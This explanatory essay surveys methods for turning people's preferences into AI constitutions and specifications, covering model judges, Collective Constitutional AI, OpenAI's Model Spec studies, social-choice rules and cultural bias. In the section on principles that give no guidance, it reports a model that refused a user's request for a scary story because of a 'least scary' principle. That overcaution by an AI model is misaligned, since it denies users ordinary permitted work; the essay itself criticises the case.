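With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote agreed on 73% of the pairs. Random choices would agree on 50%, so the principles clearly constrain the decision. But on the other 27%, the answer depended on who or what applied them. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a developer can only evaluate a constitution together with the person or model that applies it.

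The decision tree did worst because a tree small enough for people to read can't exactly reproduce a majority vote. For d principles, where d is odd, an exact tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 32,768 for 31 principles. A priority rule needs only 2d + 1, or 63, so a readable tree behaves much like a priority rule. With refined principles, the tree and the priority rule gave the same answer 95.5% of the time.

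### Five principles and two decisions

Suppose a developer has run the method on choices between pieces of career advice and kept five principles. The woman with frail parents asks whether to take the job abroad. Answer A tells her to accept and lists the steps for moving, including monthly visits home. Answer B tells her to wait until her parents have reliable care.

| Select the answer that... | Accuracy on earlier choices | Vote |
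|---|---|---|
| respects the user's duties to family | 78% | B |
| points out legal risks | 70% | not applicable |
| gives concrete steps | 66% | A |
| encourages professional growth | 62% | A |
| sounds optimistic | 58% | A |

Option A wins three to one under a majority vote, but B wins under the priority rule because the principle about family has the best record. Both rules are reasonable, and the list doesn't include a way to choose between them.

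Weighting the votes by accuracy can favor either A or B, depending on whether the principles make their mistakes independently. If they do, the right weight for a principle with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives 1.27 for B and 0.66 + 0.49 + 0.32 ≈ 1.48 for A, so A wins. But an answer that encourages growth will usually sound optimistic too, so two of the votes for A may reflect the same quality. Without the principle about optimism, A falls to 1.15 and B wins. A model judge could follow any of these rules, and a different one for the next user.

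Putting the principles in order removes the ambiguity, but somebody has to choose the order. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate, and a chatbot that should be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. The best answer could be a blunt warning that lists serious illnesses or a gentle suggestion to see a doctor, depending on how a rater ranks these aims. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic's early constitutional training used one randomly drawn principle for each judgement, which avoids the need for an order but leaves each conflict to chance.

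### When models read the same principle differently

Models can disagree about which answer a principle favors, even before their votes are combined. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same sample of principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. When a single model was asked twice, its votes matched about 81% of the time.

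Much of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model. Two different models disagree on about 28% of votes, while two runs of the same model disagree on about 19%. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by running the annotator several times and taking the most common vote. The remaining disagreement depends on which models are compared. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 80% of votes, about as often as two runs of the same model, while every pair that included the small GPT-5.4-nano agreed on only 65% to 67%. More capable models may therefore agree more often than the average suggests.

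Human-written principles have the same problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and asked five models whether chatbot answers complied with them. At least one model dissented in more than half of the cases for 20 of the rules, and in over 85% of the cases for a rule that answers should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This is a stricter test than agreement between two models, because a single dissenter out of five counts. Still, the result somewhat supports Edelman and colleagues' objection that a model fills the gaps in a written principle with patterns from its training.

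### What refinement changes

Clifford and colleagues also tried to write better principles with a procedure called ICAI+, which tests each candidate on a small sample and drops weak ones early. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it after seeing some pairs where it worked and some where it failed. The original method produced principles such as preferring the answer that uses bullet points. One refined principle is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

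Refinement raised agreement between the model judge and the majority vote from 73% to 78%. It also raised the share of choices that the majority vote reproduced by about four points, but raised the judge's share by only one. This is probably because the judge had already been supplying sensible exceptions of its own, and the refined text now states some of them, so a simple vote can apply them too. A developer can then use the majority vote, which anyone can inspect, and lose very little accuracy.

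But refinement barely changed how often models voted the same way, and they agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied (81%, down from 83%). An exception in a principle gives a model more to interpret before it can vote, such as whether the user wanted a short answer. Most of the drop in agreement came from GPT-5.4-nano.

No list of principles could reproduce 100% of held-out choices, because raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. A score of about 65% is therefore better than it may seem next to the 50% that guessing gives. A more serious concern is that very different lists can score almost the same. On PRISM, DeepSeek's original list reproduced 65.7% of choices and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's first ten principles include showing that one understands the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's include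 giving advice on cash flow and recommending regular maintenance. At most one of these lists can explain why people chose as they did, and quite possibly neither does. Principles as narrow as those about cash flow and maintenance seldom apply, so much of the score probably comes from the judge's own preferences.

### What choices leave out

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how a choice can mislead. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot says it doesn't speak the user's language and asks for English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for context. The rater preferred the longer answer. A model might infer that the rater likes detail, but the rater had written that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive. A principle favoring detail would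 fit this choice but fail whenever a long answer was rude.

A choice between two answers also can't reveal a preference about something they share. If both answers tell the woman to take the job, her choice doesn't show how she weighs her parents against her career. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examine how paired answers differ before considering which one people chose. Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which drew its answers from 21 models, the pairs differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the topic. In Community Alignment, one model had to write answers that reflected diverse values, and the pairs differed more in substance, such as how much they emphasised sustainability. A developer who wants principles about values therefore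 needs answers that differ in values.

Movva and colleagues also offer an alternative to a flat list of principles. They subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other and train a small neural network to break the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how strongly it affects the choice. The executor is therefore a weighted sum that anyone can check. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices, and at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features clearly capture some real reasons, but in about 40% of cases no active feature matched the rater's explanation.

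In ordinary chat data, most of the reasons inferred for people's choices have little to do with values. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for about 18,000 choices on Chatbot Arena. Clarity appeared in 48% of them, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%, so a constitution based on such data would mainly describe good writing.

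### Adding people's stated reasons

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses reasons that raters wrote down when they made their choices. A model rewrites each reason as one or more general principles. A program groups similar principles, and the model summarises the five most central ones in each group. Another model then applies each summary to the original pairs, and the program scores it as

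score = right votes / (pairs where it applies + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all 3 pairs it applies to scores 3/12, or 25%, while one that is right on 300 of 400 scores 300/409, or 73%.

This process produces only half of the final constitution. The other half comes from statements PRISM participants wrote in a survey about how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added these because choices between a well-behaved model's answers rarely involve serious harm, so they would hardly ever produce principles about safety.

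In their evaluation, 51 people compared a ten-principle constitution from this method with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. About 80% preferred this method's constitution, both for their own use (41 people) and for governing AI in the United States (40 people). When asked which was better grounded in morality, 43 chose this method's constitution, 2 chose the other and 6 saw no difference.

When another 50 people rated single principles without knowing which list they came from, the grounded constitution's advantage disappeared. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI scored slightly higher on average on all nine questions, though most differences were not statistically significant. Bell and colleagues take this to mean that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people liked the grounded constitution's range of topics. All 70 comments that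 mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for that constitution, and the survey statements mention these topics far more often than the raters' reasons do.

The study therefore shows that people want a constitution to cover ethics and safety, but it does not show that stated reasons produce better principles than choices alone. Researchers could test this by building two lists of principles from the same choices, one with the reasons and one without, leaving out the survey statements, and comparing how well each list predicts new choices. Even incomplete reasons can rule out explanations the rater would reject, as in the "flurk" example.

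### Writing principles that work with more than one executor

Developers can help most by writing conflicts and conditions into the text. In the example with five principles, the growth principle could become "encourage professional growth, unless someone depends on the user for care and nobody else can provide it". The steps principle could become "give concrete steps that deal with the obstacle the user named". In the woman's case, the growth principle no longer applies, and the steps principle now favours B because monthly visits don't provide daily care. B then wins under both the majority vote and the priority rule.

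These conditions have to come from the raters. A developer who invents them can make the executors agree on an answer that nobody wanted. He and colleagues showed how easily a rewrite can change a rule. They had a model revise five rules so that a judge would reach the same verdict under twelve ways of reading them, such as narrowly or broadly. In one rule, the requirement that answers "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty became a requirement that they not "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale from 0 (all twelve verdicts match) to 1 (an even split). Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe, which neither opposes nor condones cruelty, arguably breaks the old rule and satisfies the new one, so some of the added consistency may come from the new rule requiring less.

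Leaving principles vague may not help more people accept them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, studied four public online discussions and found no sign that vaguer proposals won more support across opposing groups.

They also provide a way to measure ambiguity. Several readers judge whether a text permits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share x of them says yes, the disagreement on that case is

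d = 4x(1 − x)

and the ambiguity of the text is the average over all the cases. If 27 of 30 readers say yes, d is 0.36, and if they split evenly, it is 1. In a test with 20 university speech policies, rankings based on simulated readers had a correlation of 0.48 with rankings based on real people. That is only moderate, but a model that rated the ambiguity of each policy directly did much worse. A developer shouldn't ask a model whether a principle is clear. It is better to have several models apply the principle to difficult cases and see where they differ.

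Before using a list, a developer should test it on held-out choices with at least two different models as judges and with a simple rule such as a majority vote. As with descriptions from interviews, the developer should also run one of the models without the list for comparison. The pairs on which these ways of applying the list disagree are the most useful to take back to the raters. The developer can ask the raters which answer in each pair they prefer and what would change their minds, then add their reply to the principle as a condition.

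## Combining many people's views into one specification

If the woman asking about the job abroad says nothing about herself, the model has no profile, description or past choices to go by. It uses its default behaviour, which is the same for every user who tells it equally little. Developers describe the defaults they want in a specification, such as a constitution, and must settle on one text even though users disagree.

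Developers who rely on ordinary training still combine people's views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that training on pooled comparisons acts as a voting rule, the Borda count, in which an option gets a point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Developers often adopt this rule without meaning to. If they write a specification instead, they at least have to ask whose principles to include.

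### Writing and voting on principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked members of the public to write a constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. This produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't meet, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

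Each participant cast about 38 votes, so most people never saw most of the statements. To keep out spam, the researchers also narrowed the sample to people who had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family. They assumed this would make little difference because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier condition to meet.

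### Scoring agreement across groups

A program sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and found two. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the share of each group that agrees with the statement, multiplied together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If there are more than two groups, the product has one factor per group. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and they vote on two invented statements.

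| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give clear answers | 90% | 86% | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| Put a person's own wishes before their family's | 97% | 60% | 89.6% | 0.58 |

The second statement is slightly ahead in a simple count of votes but far behind on the group-aware score, because 40% of the smaller group don't accept it. In the real project, only statements that scored at least 0.723 went into the constitution, so this one would have been left out. Huang and colleagues chose that cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic was already using.

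The score protects only the groups that the program finds. For example, the program might place 50 people from the same small religion in a group of 500. If those 50 reject a statement that everybody else accepts, the statement still scores 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 and passes easily.

Most statements scored well, with a median of 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be respectful. On more divisive questions, statements from both sides score too low to be included. For example, a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights was excluded, and so was one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The model still has to answer the woman's question, which raises a similar conflict, and without a principle it answers from its earlier training.

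### From statements to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand. Ten statements about bias and objectivity, for instance, became four. They then reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles. About half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's list, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A drawback of merging was that an idea ten people had proposed counted no more than an idea from one person.

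Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Raters compared the two models' answers, and each model received an Elo score based on how often its answers won.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
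| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The public constitution didn't damage the model's knowledge or mathematics. The 22-point gap in the last row corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it isn't clear which model the raters found safer.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The test gives a model a question about people without enough information to answer it, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and disability. This fits the public constitution's repeated emphasis on objectivity. It is weaker evidence that public participation itself reduced bias, because there was only one model of each kind and Anthropic's list of principles was more repetitive.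 A developer who wrote the same 75 principles alone would presumably have got the same model.

On a test of political opinions, the public model matched the answers of every ideological group in the United States 2 to 3 percentage points less closely. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. If so, doing what the participants asked for made the model less like them. People may want an assistant to be more impartial than they are, so a specification for a model differs from a summary of its users' opinions.

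### Principles that give no guidance

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* includes principles as vague as "The AI should be fun", Edelman and colleagues' example of an empty statement, although that statement has no counterpart in the final list. Under these principles, the model should choose the answer with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "more convenient". None of these would help a model decide whether to tell the woman to take the job or to wait.

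A clear principle can also go wrong. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. This is a single example, but the participants probably didn't mean to deny scary stories to users who ask for them, and nobody had asked them about that case.

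Other principles are usable. One is that the model should ask for clarification when it doesn't understand a question, and the public model did so when a user called the weather "squirbly". The complaint therefore applies to part of the list and to the way people wrote it. The participants never saw examples of how a model might apply a principle. Huang and colleagues suggest showing such examples, or asking people to judge particular cases, because people can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. "Respects human autonomy" could mean leaving the woman to decide alone, or helping her resist pressure from her employer.

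### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI started from cases to find out where the public disagreed with its existing specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where good behaviour is a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

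OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, guessing would give 50%, so 80% is high. But the 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, and models can interpret the same principle differently. OpenAI adds that the ranking model was trained on human preference data before it was given the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

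The next step was to turn disagreements into proposed edits, and OpenAI tried two ways of doing this:

- In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations where participants and the ranking model differed, and proposed changes to the text. The ranking model then ranked the answers again under each change, and OpenAI kept the changes that increased agreement.
- In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported or contradicted each one.

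The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed. For example, participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything when there are many participants.

Some edits were clarifications, where participants agreed with the Model Spec's intended meaning but its wording allowed another. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally, adopted some, deferred some to later work, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. One reason for rejecting edits was that people who rank single answers can't see risks that appear only at scale. A participant may reasonably see no harm in one persuasive political message, but OpenAI has to consider the effect of someone requesting a million, each aimed at a particular voter. Similarly, participants could approve of erotica without having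 to consider children's safety or emotional reliance.

OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so it doesn't know whether the participants would recognise their views in them. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All participants had to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language. In many of the 19 countries, the English requirement favours people with more education and more contact with American media, who may well agree more with a document from an American company. The study can't show how large this effect was.

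### What averaging removes

OpenAI has since returned to the same study, in which participants had also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into a public dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One version keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict. The other keeps up to four criteria per prompt that have high average ratings and seem compatible.

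In the full version, the weight of a criterion is

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of +5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that a single person wrote and rated +9 has a weight of 9, so one person can have almost as much influence as 16. But if eight people rate a criterion +8 and eight rate it −8, its weight is 0, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about.

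The short version loses more. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the four criteria, the model should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, though it can hardly do both. A parent with traditional beliefs would get an answer that contradicts the beliefs they wanted to explain. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

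In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted which of two answers ranked higher in the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, but which one an individual ranked higher only a little over 60% of the time. The gap reflects both noise in individual rankings and real disagreement that the average hides.

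### Choosing several statements for a divided public

Neither project guarantees anything to a group whose views aren't chosen. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners, where the candidates are values. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) describe a related method in *Generative Social Choice*, which selects a short list of statements, called a slate, so that every large group with a shared view has a statement it can accept. A language model can write new statements for the slate, so the choice isn't limited to those that participants propose.

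The exact guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements on the slate. Match each person to one statement so that every statement represents n/k people, rounding up or down where necessary. The slate passes if some such matching leaves no group for which all of the following hold:

- the group has at least n/k members;
- there is a possible statement, on the slate or not, that every member rates at some level θ or higher;
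- every member rates their own matched statement below θ.

Suppose twelve people rate, from 0 to 6, four statements about how a chatbot should answer questions like the woman's, and the slate has room for only three of the statements.

| Statement | Ambition first (4 people) | Independence first (4 people) | Parents first (4 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage people to take good opportunities | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
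| Leave the decision to the person | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Remind people what they owe their parents | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Give both sides and no advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

A slate of the three statements with the highest average ratings leaves out the one about what people owe their parents. The four people who put parents first all rate that statement 6 and rate nothing on the slate above 3. With 12 people and three places on the slate, a group of four is large enough (12/3 = 4), so the slate fails.

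Fish and colleagues' method instead compares each statement's fourth-highest rating, since at least four people rate the statement that highly, and picks the statement for which it is greatest. The fourth-highest rating is 6 for each of the first three statements and only 3 for the last. The method picks one of the three, sets aside the four people who rate it highest, and repeats the process with the rest. After three rounds, the slate contains the first three statements, and everyone has one they rate 6. If only three people had put parents first, they would not have been guaranteed a statement.

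In practice, a model has to write the candidate statements and use what each person has written to predict how that person would rate them. The proof assumes that the model does both perfectly. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the guarantee to models that make limited errors, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion in August 2024. A hundred US residents described their views at length and rated five example statements. GPT-4o's predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. The method then produced a slate of five statements. Three were clearly in favour of legal abortion and one was against. The fifth expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of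 special hardship.

A hundred new people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". GPT-4o did nearly as well when the researchers simply gave it everyone's answers and asked for five statements, with 78 people choosing one of the same top two ratings.

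The researchers also looked for groups with a claim to a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had 5 members when they tested their own slate and 9 when they tested the simple one, both well below the 20 required for a violation. This check covered only the statements on the two slates, so it can't rule out a violation involving some other statement. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend also letting participants vote on each other's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

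A slate doesn't determine what a model should do by default, because its statements can contradict each other. Fish and colleagues designed it to represent opinions, and it suits Overton pluralism well. A model could give the woman all three views from the example, each of which represents a third of the people asked. But if a user requests something that the model must either do or refuse, somebody still has to pick one rule.

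### What each rule does to a minority

The example of the twelve people shows how much the result depends on the rule for combining their views. In the table, a rating of 3 or higher counts as agreement, and the grouping program is assumed to put the people who favour ambition and independence in the same group.

| Rule | Result | Effect on the four who put parents first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Leave the decision to the person | The majority overrules them |
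| Agreement across groups | Give both sides and no advice | They block what they reject but don't get what they want |
| Slate of three | Encouragement, free choice and duty to parents | They get one statement of the three |

Requiring agreement across groups gives each group the program identifies something close to a veto. That protects minorities from principles they can't accept, but it also lets a small group block a principle that would help another minority. If no principle passes, the model keeps its earlier behaviour, so a veto favours whatever the developer had already trained.

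Researchers have proposed intermediate rules. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt the proportional veto, which gives larger groups more power to block options. In their version, that power also depends on how many people approve of the option being blocked. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) sets a limit on how badly any individual or group may fare and maximises total welfare within that limit. The paper tests this on human preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation and food distribution. The approach makes the protection explicit, but it requires someone to quantify the harm.

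A developer could reasonably adopt the compromise for the woman's question, since giving both sides does the majority little harm and she can always ask for advice. The same rule would work poorly for questions about medical facts, where a group that rejects the evidence could block a correct answer. A developer probably needs different rules for different parts of a specification.

### Who has the final say

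In both projects, the company or its partners decided who could take part, which views qualified and how to word them. The public had influence but no power to make changes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) rightly argues that written principles make democratic debate about a model's values easier than raters' choices do, because people can read them. But being able to read a principle does not give people a way to change it.

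OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains which parts of the spec are fixed. Neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of priority among instructions. No user can get help building a bomb, for example. Everything else is a default. Users can change the tone just by the way they write, but they have to ask explicitly for the model to depart from defaults such as objectivity, as the woman would if she told it to argue only for staying.

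Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of proposals. In its 2025 study, OpenAI said that public input was less likely to change higher-priority rules. The public therefore has the most influence over behaviour that users can already change themselves.

A company has good reasons to exempt some rules from a public vote. A majority might want to remove a protection that only a minority needs, and participants who judge one answer at a time can't assess a risk such as mass manipulation. But the exemption also lets the company refuse a change because it would be expensive or embarrassing. One of the three goals that OpenAI lists for the Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate", which could cover many reasons for refusing. A company can make its refusals easier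 to check by publishing each proposal it rejects, along with its reasons. It could go further by naming in advance the subjects on which it will accept the public's decision.

### Whose culture a constitution comes from

Anthropic's older list of 58 principles draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice on safety, and proposals from other organisations. Four of the principles concern people outside the rich West. Under these, the model is to choose the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to, for example, a "non-western audience". This approach treats such people as an audience that might take offence and gives them no part in writing the rules.

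The public constitution did no better on this point, since all its authors lived in the United States. One of the researchers' opening statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but none of the final 75 principles mentions them. CIP hopes that communities around the world will use similar methods to train models for their own needs.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with average answers from 90 countries on 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries differ most, such as those about homosexuality, religion and military rule. Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany (a correlation of 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least similar to those of Libya (0.28) and Pakistan (0.29). The United States ranked fourteenth in similarity.

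On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average, and Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds". Comparing Claude with national averages exaggerates how much it differs from people. A country's average includes people who disagree with each other, so it rarely falls near the end of a scale. Individuals with firm views often answer near the end, and millions of them could give the same answers as Claude.

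Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Claude changed its tone somewhat but not its position. He treats this as a failure to adapt, but a model that changed its position because of a country's name might only be repeating a stereotype. A fairer test would tell the model what the user believes.

The study also can't show that the constitution caused the pattern, because it didn't include a version of Claude trained without one. The texts the model first learned from could have caused it instead. The study matched its questions to the older list of principles, so its results may not hold for models trained on the longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

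To let people in other countries help write a specification, a developer would have to let them propose statements in their own languages before anyone else decides what the vote is about. The scoring would have to change too. If 19 countries each counted as a group and 95% of people in each agreed with a statement, its group-aware score would be 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38, which is below the 0.723 cut-off that Huang and colleagues used for two groups. A developer could instead use the lowest level of agreement in any country, which in this case is 95%.

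## Describing the values of a culture or group

A developer can write a separate description of each group's values, rather than one specification for everybody, and give the model whichever description fits the user. It isn't obvious which description fits the woman with the job offer. She was born in one country and may move to another. She may share a language with people in several countries, a religion with only some of her neighbours, and an online forum with strangers who also look after their parents.

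### Choosing the group

Most researchers define groups by country, because surveys already report results by country. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language, values or practices as interchangeable with culture. People in one country disagree with each other, and religious and linguistic communities cross borders. Members of an online community chose to join it, so they may share an interest and little else. A demographic subgroup, such as women over 60, is easy to define, but membership doesn't explain why any particular woman believes what she does.

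A model can always identify the language a user is writing in, but answering in that language does not ensure that it reflects the values of the people who speak it. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put survey questions to an Anthropic model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers in Russian were still closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and parts of Europe than to opinion in Russia. That model is now old, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, report that models built for particular regions often write the local language well but still reflect American values.

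Groupings larger than a country can be even odder. Agarwal and colleagues chose a varied set of countries using the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The map puts Zimbabwe in the same "African-Islamic" group as Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

A more careful approach is to combine several signs of membership. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* for Re3Culture, a dataset about China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They considered each person's nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and sense of identity together, then recruited people of different ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups. On Schwartz's ten values, the average difference between these subgroups within a culture was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between cultures.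 Some of the difference within cultures is noise, because averages for small subgroups vary more by chance, but a description that names only the culture still leaves out a great deal.

### Survey answers

Durmus and colleagues gathered 2,556 multiple-choice questions into the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. Most come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and 353 come from the World Values Survey. The dataset gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. WorldValuesBench also draws on the World Values Survey but adds respondents' demographic details. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) note in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* that even strong models struggle to reproduce the spread of answers in WorldValuesBench. OpinionQA covers only the United States and lets researchers compare demographic groups there.

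Surveys reach people who would not join a chatbot study. For the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, trained interviewers interview people face to face, using questionnaires translated into widely spoken languages. The sample in each country is usually at least 1,200 people, chosen to represent the whole population.

The drawback of surveys is that respondents must choose from fixed options. One survey question is whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce. A respondent who would say yes for farm work and no for nursing has to pick a general level of agreement or "don't know". Similarly, if the woman were asked about duties to parents in a survey, she could not say that good paid care would change her answer. Surveys also measure general attitudes, and it is unclear how these relate to how people want a chatbot to answer.

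### Conversations rated by identified people

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to describe their values in their own words, write instructions for an ideal assistant, and then talk to chatbots. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

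PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English and did paid tasks online, and more than 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. Its Japanese participants could therefore argue about politics in English, which is unusual in Japan. Participants also chose their own topics, which complicates comparisons. People in the United States brought up abortion more often than people in any other region, so a difference in average ratings between countries may partly reflect what people talked about.

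Participants could write whatever they liked about their values, but they could only rate the answers that models produced. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, show how serious this limit is. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each. Two of these took opposite sides on some dimension of values and one was balanced. Most requests concerned two dimensions from Inglehart and Welzel's work:

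- traditional versus secular-rational values, which contrasts religion and custom with reason and social change;
- survival versus self-expression values, which contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

About 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each saw 20 of the requests in a local language and chose among the three answers and a standard answer from Llama 3.3. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed.

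People's choices varied widely within each country, and the two dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. The models were far more alike. In English, nearly all their answers leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values, while only 41% of the human scores did. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, as developers usually do for raters, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help. If raters had been given four such answers to the woman's question, those who put parents first would often have found none that reflected their view.

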